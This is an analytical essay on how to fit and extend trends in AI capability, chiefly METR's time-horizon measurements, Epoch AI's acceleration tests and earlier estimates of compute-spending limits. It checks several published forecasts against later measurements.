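These errors are a poor guide to which curve is right. METR's exponential is a special case of the product of exponentials, with γ₂ set to zero, so the product should fit at least as well. The product's error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted the product models to passes and fails on individual tasks, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise the error in the table. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their product models have more parameters than METR's line.

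Measuring errors in minutes gives the early models almost no weight. A curve that gave GPT-4 a time horizon of zero would be off by 5 minutes, the same error as putting GPT-5 at 132 minutes instead of 137. On a logarithmic scale, the four newest models all lie above the straight line fitted to the 15 models in the sample, whereas an approaching ceiling would tend to put them below it.

#### The forecast against the measurements

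Data published before the paper came out already contradicted the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's horizons for o3 and Grok 4, the models released on either side of the fitted inflection date, were 91 and 110 minutes, which puts the ceiling at around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the sample, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, an estimate METR published in December 2025. Although Ge and colleagues did not offer the single curve as a forecast, they used it to argue that the inflection point had passed.

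The product model's forecast stayed accurate for only slightly longer. It follows METR's exponential trend until July 2026, and that trend gives a time horizon of just under three hours for early February. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that month. Part of the gap comes from METR's newer task suite, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by a factor of 1.6, but dividing the Opus 4.6 estimate by that factor still leaves almost eight hours.

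The plateau would come at roughly ten hours, because METR's line reaches just under five hours in early July 2026 and a component at its inflection point can at most double. The lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, was 11.3 hours, and the November 2026 update found horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Estimates for single models are very uncertain (the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours), but the measurements rose above the forecast and did not level off when predicted.

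This does not refute the more general argument. If progress consists of successive techniques that each level off, a straight line on a logarithmic chart means that new techniques have arrived in time to replace the old ones, and past data can't guarantee that the next one will. Ge and colleagues project a plateau only if there is no further breakthrough as large as reasoning. That condition makes their thesis hard to refute, since its defenders can count any continued growth as evidence of a breakthrough. Ge and colleagues also describe continued exponential growth as plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are.

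### Four curves through the same results

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* uses METR's pass/fail results rather than its published horizons. It estimates the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulty and the trend in ability together, rather than in METR's two steps, and it lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It fits four alternative shapes for the trend in ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in horizons.

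All four curves predicted held-out results about equally well. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The other curves have no single doubling time. The table gives the average dates at which each reaches a 50 per cent horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95 per cent intervals in parentheses. The post takes the 125-year threshold from AI Futures, a forecasting group that associates it with AI that can automate coding. The last column gives an average doubling time, which is the time between the two average dates divided by 10.6, the number of doublings from one month to 125 years.

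| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years | Average doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) | 4.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) | 2.7 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) | 2.4 months |
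| Curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never | None |

The three curves without a ceiling reach a one-month horizon at dates that differ by up to ten months. For a 125-year horizon, the dates differ by up to two years and seven months, and the curve with a ceiling almost never reaches that horizon.

The data do rule out some shapes. The power law can bend either way, and the fit favoured an upward bend, so within that family there was no support for growth slower than exponential. Another fit used a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

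A METR researcher commented that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the early years badly. The author then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. The longer series has a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, which a single smooth curve does not fit well. The author wanted to try a line with a break but did not do so.

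The post also claims that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and the hardest ones pull down a model's average success. But a statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ because the two analyses treat tasks with estimated human times differently. Either correction would move the trend line up or down but provides little evidence about its shape.

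### Whether the logistic method creates the trend

Another objection is that METR's method would produce an exponential trend from almost any progress. *How to game the METR plot* claims that the steady doubling emerges "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve METR fits to each model's results. In support, the post reconstructs the trend using only the models' overall success rates and the task lengths, with the same logistic slope for every model, so which tasks a model had solved did not affect the result.

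One can get the same result without a logistic curve. Suppose that the tasks are spread evenly along a logarithmic scale covering 17 doublings of length, and that a model solves every task up to some length and none beyond it. If S is the share it solves and t₀ the length of the shortest task, then

log₂ h = log₂ t₀ + 17 × S

Each additional 6 percentage points of score, about one seventeenth of the full score, doubles the horizon. This matches the ratio Lewis found in METR's real data. The exponential relation between score and horizon therefore comes from the spacing of the tasks.

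A METR employee who read the post replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth in horizons. Another reader estimated success at each task length using only tasks of similar length, without assuming a shape for the whole curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals.

Another problem with the objection is that the formula relating scores to horizons contains no dates. Horizons grow exponentially if scores rise by the same number of points each year, but if scores stall for a year, horizons stall too. METR's data could have shown a stall, but the raw scores rose faster over time, even before any conversion to minutes. In Epoch AI's copy of the original results, the average score rose from 36 per cent for GPT-4 to 49 per cent for o1-preview 18 months later, or about 9 points a year. It then rose to 75 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 after another 14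 months, or about 22 points a year.

The post's criticism that parts of the chart rest on few tasks is better supported. During most of 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 per cent of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 59 minutes because it solved none of the six lasting two to four hours. Many tasks in the one-to-four-hour range were cyber-security contests and machine-learning problems, which developers were already training their models on, so an exponential trend on these tasks may not hold for other work.

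The post also questions whether length predicts difficulty among tasks that take a minute or more. One reader removed the shorter tasks and found that success still fell by 7 to 8 percentage points per doubling of length, almost the same as before. R² dropped from 0.83 to 0.51, partly because length explains less of the variation in success when the range of lengths is narrower.

### Testing for a change of pace

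A test for a break adds one term to the straight line:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is either the logarithm of a horizon or an ECI value in points, and τ is the date of the break. The slope is b before that date and b + c after it, so testing for a break means testing whether c is reliably different from zero. Steady curvature requires a different formula, such as y = a + b × t + c × t², in which the slope changes by the same amount every year.

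Epoch AI applied the first formula to the ECI. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an 85 per cent increase in pace.

A line with a break always fits at least as well as a line without one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The break reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. In 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the line with a break scored better about 90 per cent of the time on AIC and 80 per cent on BIC. The 90 per cent intervals are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The evidence that the pace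 rose is fairly good, but the date is uncertain by more than a year. Epoch found a similar change in METR's horizons, with growth 40 per cent faster from October 2024.

This test only compares a break with a straight line. Epoch notes that it did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, which would also fit better than a straight line if growth had sped up gradually. A break and a smooth curve are very hard to tell apart. Suppose a horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every three and a half months for the next two. A quadratic curve can stay within 0.21 doublings of that broken line for all four years. The models in the worked example at the start scatter by 0.34 doublings, which would hide the difference. The curves separate quickly after the data end, with the quadratic 2.8 times as high as the broken line after one year and more than 12 times as high after two.

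Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made the comparison with smooth curves by fitting eight curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits. Epoch tested each curve in a way that exposes overfitting. It fitted the curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

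The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. For each measure, however, several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate. Reasoning models also arrived at the same time as more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and the fit can't separate their effects.

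WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. None of the smooth curves in the comparison could bend downward, so the test was well suited to detecting acceleration but would have been slower to detect a levelling-off.

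A faulty scale can also make steady growth look like acceleration. METR reported in January 2026 that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, the newest models' horizons are too long as well, which would bend the trend upward at the end even if growth were steady. This can't explain the whole acceleration, since the ECI doesn't use human times.

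### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The strongest claim of a further acceleration concerns a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and included unreleased Anthropic models. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

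The 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes in points per year. It means that Anthropic's models progressed about as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate, not that they became 1.9 times as capable. Drawing on more than the index, METR judges that improvement on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast overall as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

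The result depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR says this lower ratio may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

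A ratio of average slopes doesn't show whether progress sped up or jumped once. If a company normally gains 15 points a year, a single jump of 13 points will make that year look almost twice as fast even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change. The argument for a lasting change of slope depends on the unreleased models, which raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. A few months is a short period for judging a slope.

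The shape of the curve also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it. If better models speed up the work on their successors, the pace should keep rising, as in superexponential growth. A one-off improvement in training methods would instead produce a break and then a new steady pace. One year of scores is too little to distinguish these patterns, and METR's guess about the cause rests largely on other evidence.

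Most of that evidence is not public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" had been redacted. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR took no payment for the assessment, and it was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. But outsiders can't refit the curve or try a different start date, as they have with METR's time horizons.

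An earlier Anthropic report shows how much the choice of what to publish can matter. In August 2026 the company wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. From one indicator in that version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. If Anthropic releases the three models, other evaluators can run public benchmarks on them and check whether their scores lie on the steeper line.

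## What must be added to turn a fitted trend into a forecast

"It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025" describes measurements that METR has already made. "It will be 32 times larger in three years" applies the same rate to models that nobody has built yet. The course page *AI Doubling Rate* takes this step in a table. It starts from a time horizon of 5 hours in November 2025, doubles it every seven months and arrives at 160 hours, about one working month, in October 2028. The arithmetic is correct, since 35 months contain five doublings and five doublings multiply a quantity by 32. Whether the result is a good guide to October 2028 depends on four premises that the fit doesn't supply:

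1. The causes of past growth persist, or new causes replace them at the same combined rate.
2. No limit, such as money, chips or electricity, binds before the end date.
3. The metric keeps its meaning at higher values, so that a 160-hour horizon is the same kind of thing as a 5-hour one.
4. The forecaster carries the uncertainty of the fit forward to the end date.

Carrying the uncertainty in the doubling time into a forecast is mostly arithmetic. Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. At the two ends of that interval, a 5-hour horizon grows to between 108 and 427 hours by October 2028, and it reaches 160 hours between March 2028 and March 2029. The same uncertainty therefore looks large in a forecast of the horizon's length on a given date, but modest in a forecast of when the horizon will reach a given length.

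Errors in the slope matter far more here than errors in the starting point. An earlier version of the same paper gives an example that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and uses a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

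### Conditional projections and forecasts

A conditional projection gives the value that follows if the trend continues. It can be perfectly correct even if the trend breaks the next day. A forecast gives a probability for the event itself, so whoever makes it has to consider the cases in which the trend doesn't continue, and decide how likely each of them is:

P(event) = Σ P(event if scenario) × P(scenario)

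Suppose someone wants the probability that a model will reach a one-month horizon by the end of 2029. To use invented numbers, the probability might be 70 per cent if the old trend continues, 98 per cent if growth speeds up and 10 per cent if it slows down. If these scenarios are given weights of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the overall probability is about 65 per cent. A fitted trend helps to estimate the 70 per cent, but the weights come from judgement about the causes and limits of growth.

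METR's best-known projection has an interval around it, but it is still conditional on the trend continuing. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a 50 per cent horizon of one month, defined as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to cover their cost after about that long. The paper's introduction gives a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031, with a central estimate of mid-2029. Its closing discussion gives mid-2030 as the later date, which fits better with the stated 80 per cent interval of about two years. If growth followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, half the probability would fall in 2027 or even late 2026.

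Kwa and colleagues calculated the range by perturbing their data 10,000 times, resampling the tasks, runs and models and adding noise to the human times. The range therefore reflects only uncertainty about the past trend. They say that most of their uncertainty is about whether the trend will change and whether results on their tasks carry over to real work, and that the range covers neither. Anyone who reads it as an 80 per cent chance of month-long tasks by mid-2030 or mid-2031 is tacitly assuming that the trend will hold and that the results will carry over.

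### How long developers could pay for the compute trend

Training compute offers the best test of these premises, because people examined its limits years ago and we can now compare their conclusions with what happened. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford this growth.

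Spending grows more slowly than compute because computation gets cheaper. If compute doubles every d months and the price of a computation halves every p months, spending doubles every c months, where

1/c = 1/d − 1/p

Carey set d to 3.5 months and assumed that the price would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, or halve every 14 to 43 months. Spending then doubles every 3.8 to 4.6 months, or rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 years because a footnote uses years per tenfold increase as if it were tenfold increases per year. This error changes the results by a few months.

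Carey took AlphaGo Zero as the starting point and estimated that it had cost about $10 million. The private ceiling was $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. The government ceiling was $200 billion, or 1 per cent of US GDP, roughly the share the Manhattan Project reached.

| Ceiling | Multiple of starting cost | Years left, Carey | Years left, slip corrected |
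|---|---|---|---|
| Company, $20 billion | 2,000 | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| US government, $200 billion | 20,000 | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| US government, with chips another 1,000 times cheaper | 20 million | 8.2 to 10.2 | 7.7 to 9.3 |

A hundredfold error in the ceiling would change the answer by only two or three years, so such a calculation can be useful even when its inputs are rough guesses. Carey called the figures upper bounds and warned that the trend could end sooner for other reasons. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had publicly forecast a longer trend, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the growth to continue for five years on existing hardware. Carey's figures conflicted with this because he thought no company could pay for the growth for that long.

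#### The second estimate, from 2022

Lohn and Musser (2022) returned to the question at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, in a report with the same title as OpenAI's, *AI and Compute*. They priced compute at Google's public rates for its TPU chips, about $450 for a petaFLOPS-day. That unit is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On the 3.4-month trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. They then looked up when the trend would pass the cost of some famous projects:

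| Comparison | Cost | Date on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | | June 2026 |

Falling compute prices would delay the crossing only slightly. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, projected spending would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. With a doubling every two years, it would do so in May 2027. The delay is short because, by the formula above, a price that halves every 24 months lengthens the doubling time of spending only from 3.4 months to 4.0.

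Lohn and Musser got an earlier date from the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that each chip lasted three years. By December 2025, a single model on the trend would have needed every such chip in the world for the chips' whole working lives. If their estimate of supply was ten times too low, the date would be one year later. They also described a technical obstacle. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor, and moving results between thousands of processors causes delays that get worse with size. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

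#### What happened to the trend

The trend had probably broken already. Lohn and Musser note that GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, when the trend implied 20,000. Their low estimate of its training cost is $1.65 million, though $4.6 million is probably closer. The largest training runs therefore fell behind the trend when they cost less than a thousandth of Carey's private ceiling. This is consistent with what Carey wrote, because a ceiling gives the latest date at which a trend can end, but it shows that the ceiling is a poor guide to when the trend will actually end.

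The gap between the 3.4-month doubling trend and actual training runs kept widening. Grok 4's training run, the largest in Epoch AI's data, comes to 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. The trend passed that level in September 2022, nearly three years before xAI released the model in July 2025. Anyone who had extended the trend to the release date without considering what might limit it would have predicted a run about a thousand times as large.

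But compute kept growing, rising about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or one doubling every 5.8 months. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* describes the compute of the largest models as growing more slowly in the early 2020s. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the increase over 13 years at 350 million-fold, which works out to one doubling every 5.5 months. Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate couldn't last. But they advised policymakers to put less weight on buying compute and more on training people because they also thought scaling itself was running out, and that judgement has held up less well.

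How soon a trend reaches a limit of this kind depends on its growth rate. If prices stay flat, a 20,000-fold rise in spending takes about four years when compute doubles every 3.4 months and almost seven years when it doubles every 5.8 months. In March 2024, CNAS (2024) published another projection, much less restrictive than the one from 2022. In that projection, once gains from better algorithms are counted, training runs with the equivalent of a million times GPT-4's compute are possible within the expected limits on cost and hardware, without government money.

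### Whether fast compute growth is good news

A limit on compute matters for a forecast of capability only if compute was driving progress. If it was, the finding that compute had been growing very fast can be read in two ways. OpenAI presented it as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could support the opposite conclusion.

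His argument starts from the fact that OpenAI's analysis changed the estimate of how much compute had gone into AI systems, but not anyone's view of how good the systems were. If progress was the same and compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit of compute must have contributed less. Suppose that some score doubles every year and people believe compute does too. They would conclude that one doubling of compute produces one doubling of the score. If compute in fact doubled every 3.4 months, each doubling of the score took three and a half doublings of compute. Compute can't grow that fast for long, so progress should slow sharply when that growth ends. In the example, if compute went back to doubling once a year, the score would grow at less than a third of its earlier rate.

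Garfinkel considered this the default reading, because researchers in other fields treat rapidly rising inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research for decades while the rate of new drugs has stayed flat. He allowed an exception if some amount of compute were nearly enough for human-level ability, since fast growth in compute would then bring that ability sooner, whatever the returns had been so far.

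Carey had tried to estimate such thresholds. By the median estimate, simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaFLOPS-days, and Carey thought the trend would pass that amount within three and a half years. Grok 4's training compute came close to it in 2025. However, the estimates Carey collected range from 200 to 7 × 10¹³ petaFLOPS-days, so almost any training run of the past decade is above some threshold and below another. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all the steps of the threshold argument convincing.

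He predicted that compute growth and progress would both slow. Compute growth did, but progress did not obviously slow with it, and most of the evidence points to a faster pace since 2024. METR's series begins in 2019, after the period of fastest compute growth, so we can't tell from it whether progress was even faster before then. But someone who expected to be "underwhelmed" after the slowdown would not have predicted the horizons of 2025 and 2026. Part of the progress came from better algorithms and new training methods, which a calculation based only on compute leaves out.

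### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put algorithms into the calculation. In their model a time horizon h depends on training compute C multiplied by a factor A for the quality of the algorithms:

h = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also use compute. The model borrows an equation from the economics of innovation in which the growth of A depends on E, the compute that a company spends on experiments:

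dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into steady growth too, at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experiments keep a constant share of total compute, everything on the right-hand side grows in step with that total, and the result is

growth of h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

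where the growth rates are slopes on a logarithmic chart and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent with the algorithms unchanged. Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant as well. The growth of horizons is then proportional to the growth of compute. If compute takes twice as long to double, so do horizons.

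Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so a tenfold increase in compute with the same algorithms multiplies the horizon by 2.8. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Together, these values make the horizon's slope about 0.89 times that of compute, and the two lines are nearly parallel on their chart of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's projection of its own spending to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, implies that compute will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In a forecast based on this projection, the 50 per cent horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The 80 per cent horizon reaches that length seven years later than on the simple trend.

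The higher standard suffers more because the model reaches it later. The delay to any milestone is

delay = doublings still to go when growth slows × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, so a forecaster who expects one can't add the same delay to every date. If growth slows from one doubling every 7 months to one every 14, a milestone one doubling away arrives 7 months late and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. Horizons at 80 per cent success are four to six times shorter than at 50 per cent, so they need two to two and a half more doublings to reach the same milestone and are delayed more.

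#### How well the model holds up

The central result relies on two lines that were both straight over the same years, and any two such lines are proportional whether or not one causes the other. The team therefore looked for separate evidence in two openly available model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute differs. If γ is constant, a log-log plot of horizon against compute should show a straight line with the same slope for each family. One common slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups, and 95 per cent after the team adjusted for models that used their compute inefficiently.

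The points flatten a little at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delays grew, and a one-week horizon came seven years late instead of two. They call the experimental evidence limited, and they inferred most of the horizons in it from benchmark scores rather than measuring them directly. The model implies algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, which agrees with earlier work, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

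A more serious problem is that the model treats compute as the only input to research, which rules out by assumption that AI systems could speed up their own development without more hardware. In an appendix the team adds the number of human researchers as an input, and halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of horizons by 45 per cent instead of 50, but this version still doesn't cover the case in which AI does the researchers' work. In its October 2026 assessment, METR tentatively attributed Anthropic's doubled pace of progress mostly to AI, after ruling out faster growth in training compute. If that is right, the proportionality between compute growth and horizon growth failed at one leading company within a year of the paper. METR's finding is very uncertain, and the model could still describe what happens if spending falls sharply. But its dates of 2033 and later hold only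 if compute remains the bottleneck.

*METR Time Horizons* gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. It attributes the fast pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which began as a small part of developers' compute. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total compute spending only until it makes up a large share of that total. The post therefore predicted that horizons would return to a slower pace of growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and shows no slowdown so far, although a line fitted over several years would take time to show one.

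### Whether a month-long horizon means the same thing

A forecast that extends METR's trend beyond its longest tasks also assumes that longer tasks differ from shorter ones only in length. METR defines the horizon in terms of serial human labour, so the parts of a long task have to depend on each other. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that much month-long work has this structure. People can usually divide a software project that would take one person several months into tickets for different colleagues.

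If so, an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Its horizon in hours of solo human work would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need, since extra people can't shorten a fully serial task. Cotra doubts that the division would work completely, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

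The definition also means that the exponential must eventually break down if AI becomes good enough. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to do every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so extending it can't give a date for such a system.

Real work also differs from METR's tasks of the same length. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents to negotiate or compete with, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and the environment doesn't change until the model acts. Models did worse on the messier half of METR's tasks than on the tidier half, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some support for using the slope outside the test suite, even where the horizons overstate what models can do.

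### The 207-day trend against later measurements

Enough time has passed to check the projection on new models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would have grown to 3.2 hours in that time, but METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The two measurements come from different editions of METR's method. The 60-minute horizon is from the January 2026 edition, and the 12-hour horizon includes the March 2026 correction. According to METR (2026), that correction lowered recent models' horizons the most, so it can't have created the gap. The 207-day doubling time also comes from the original task suite, but the change of suite explains only part of the gap, as it did for Ge and colleagues' forecast. Even the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, about 5 hours,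 is above the projection.

The table shows what several published doubling times give for the same date, again starting from 60 minutes.

| Doubling time | Origin | Projected horizon, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Slow end of the 2025 paper's interval | 2.7 hours |
| 207 days | 2025 paper, models from 2019 | 3.2 hours |
| 166 days | Fast end of the 2025 paper's interval | 4.2 hours |
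| 143 days | 2025 paper, models of 2024 only | 5.4 hours |
| 89 days | January 2026 edition, models from 2024 | 14.8 hours |

Only the 89-day doubling time gives a forecast as high as 12 hours, but METR fitted it to models released during the year in question, so it is not an independent prediction. The measured value is almost two doublings above the 207-day line, far more than the usual scatter of a third of a doubling. The first premise failed, because the causes of growth changed in a way that made progress faster. Kwa and colleagues had seen a hint of this in o3, which was further above their long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

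The paper's range of dates for month-long tasks now looks late. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. That would happen in April 2028 at the old doubling time of 207 days, a little before the range begins, or in June 2027 at 131 days. These dates depend on a single imprecise measurement and on the same four premises.

#### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year that show how a forecaster can use a trend without simply extrapolating it. The longest reported time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by 31 December. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and about 40 hours. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, she followed the trend of 15.5 points a year from the top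 score of 154, which gave a median of 169.

By 5 March, Cotra had written that her software forecasts felt "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, with ten months left in the year. She didn't take that estimate literally, because its interval was so wide, but she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

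Both guesses are close to straight lines from Opus 4.5, with different doubling times:

| Doubling time | Horizon on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 40 hours |
| 89 days | 110 hours |

Her January median is near the first row, her 80th percentile matches the second, and her revised guess is near the third. In her original range, she allowed for a moderately faster trend but gave little weight to the fastest one that METR published two weeks later. Most of the uncertainty was about which trend to extend.

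METR's tests may never show which guess was better. Its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, run from 11.3 hours, which is below her January range, to more than 270 hours, which is well above her revised guess.

Cotra had not always been too cautious. A year earlier, she overestimated almost all of the benchmark scores she forecast for the end of 2025. In the same exercise, she expected the revenue of the leading AI companies to rise to about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion, although she suspects that the baseline she was given was too low. Other forecasters also revised their forecasts quickly in early 2026. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One of its forecasters moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because the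 group had switched to METR's January edition and added newly tested models.

### The case for extending the line

Despite these problems, simple trends have often predicted better than people who judged that the trends must stop. The plateau that Ge and colleagues projected for mid-2026 did not appear. Lohn and Musser expected AI research to turn away from brute-force scaling, but training compute kept doubling every five to six months. The 207-day line was too low for February 2026, and a forecast of slower growth would have been further off.

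This might happen repeatedly because people who argue that a trend must end usually point to one cause that is running out. A trend that has lasted for many doublings has often continued after several earlier causes ran out, because people with money at stake look for substitutes. Forecasters can see the method that is reaching its limit more easily than the one that will replace it. Someone who extends the line doesn't need to know what comes next, and commits to a number that others can check. Trends can be evidence against alarming forecasts as well as dismissive ones. Until early 2026, Cotra could cite the slow growth of horizons as a reason to think that AI would not take over AI research within the year. After Opus 4.6, she wrote that she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out.

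The 3.4-month compute trend is the counterexample. It had held for six years and 18 doublings, but those who said it had to end were right. Unlike other sceptics, they based their objection on a calculation. Carey compared the growth of spending with the largest budgets in the world and found that it could continue for a few years at most. Such an objection deserves more weight than a general sense that growth can't continue, and it applies most strongly to the steepest trends, which reach their limits soonest.

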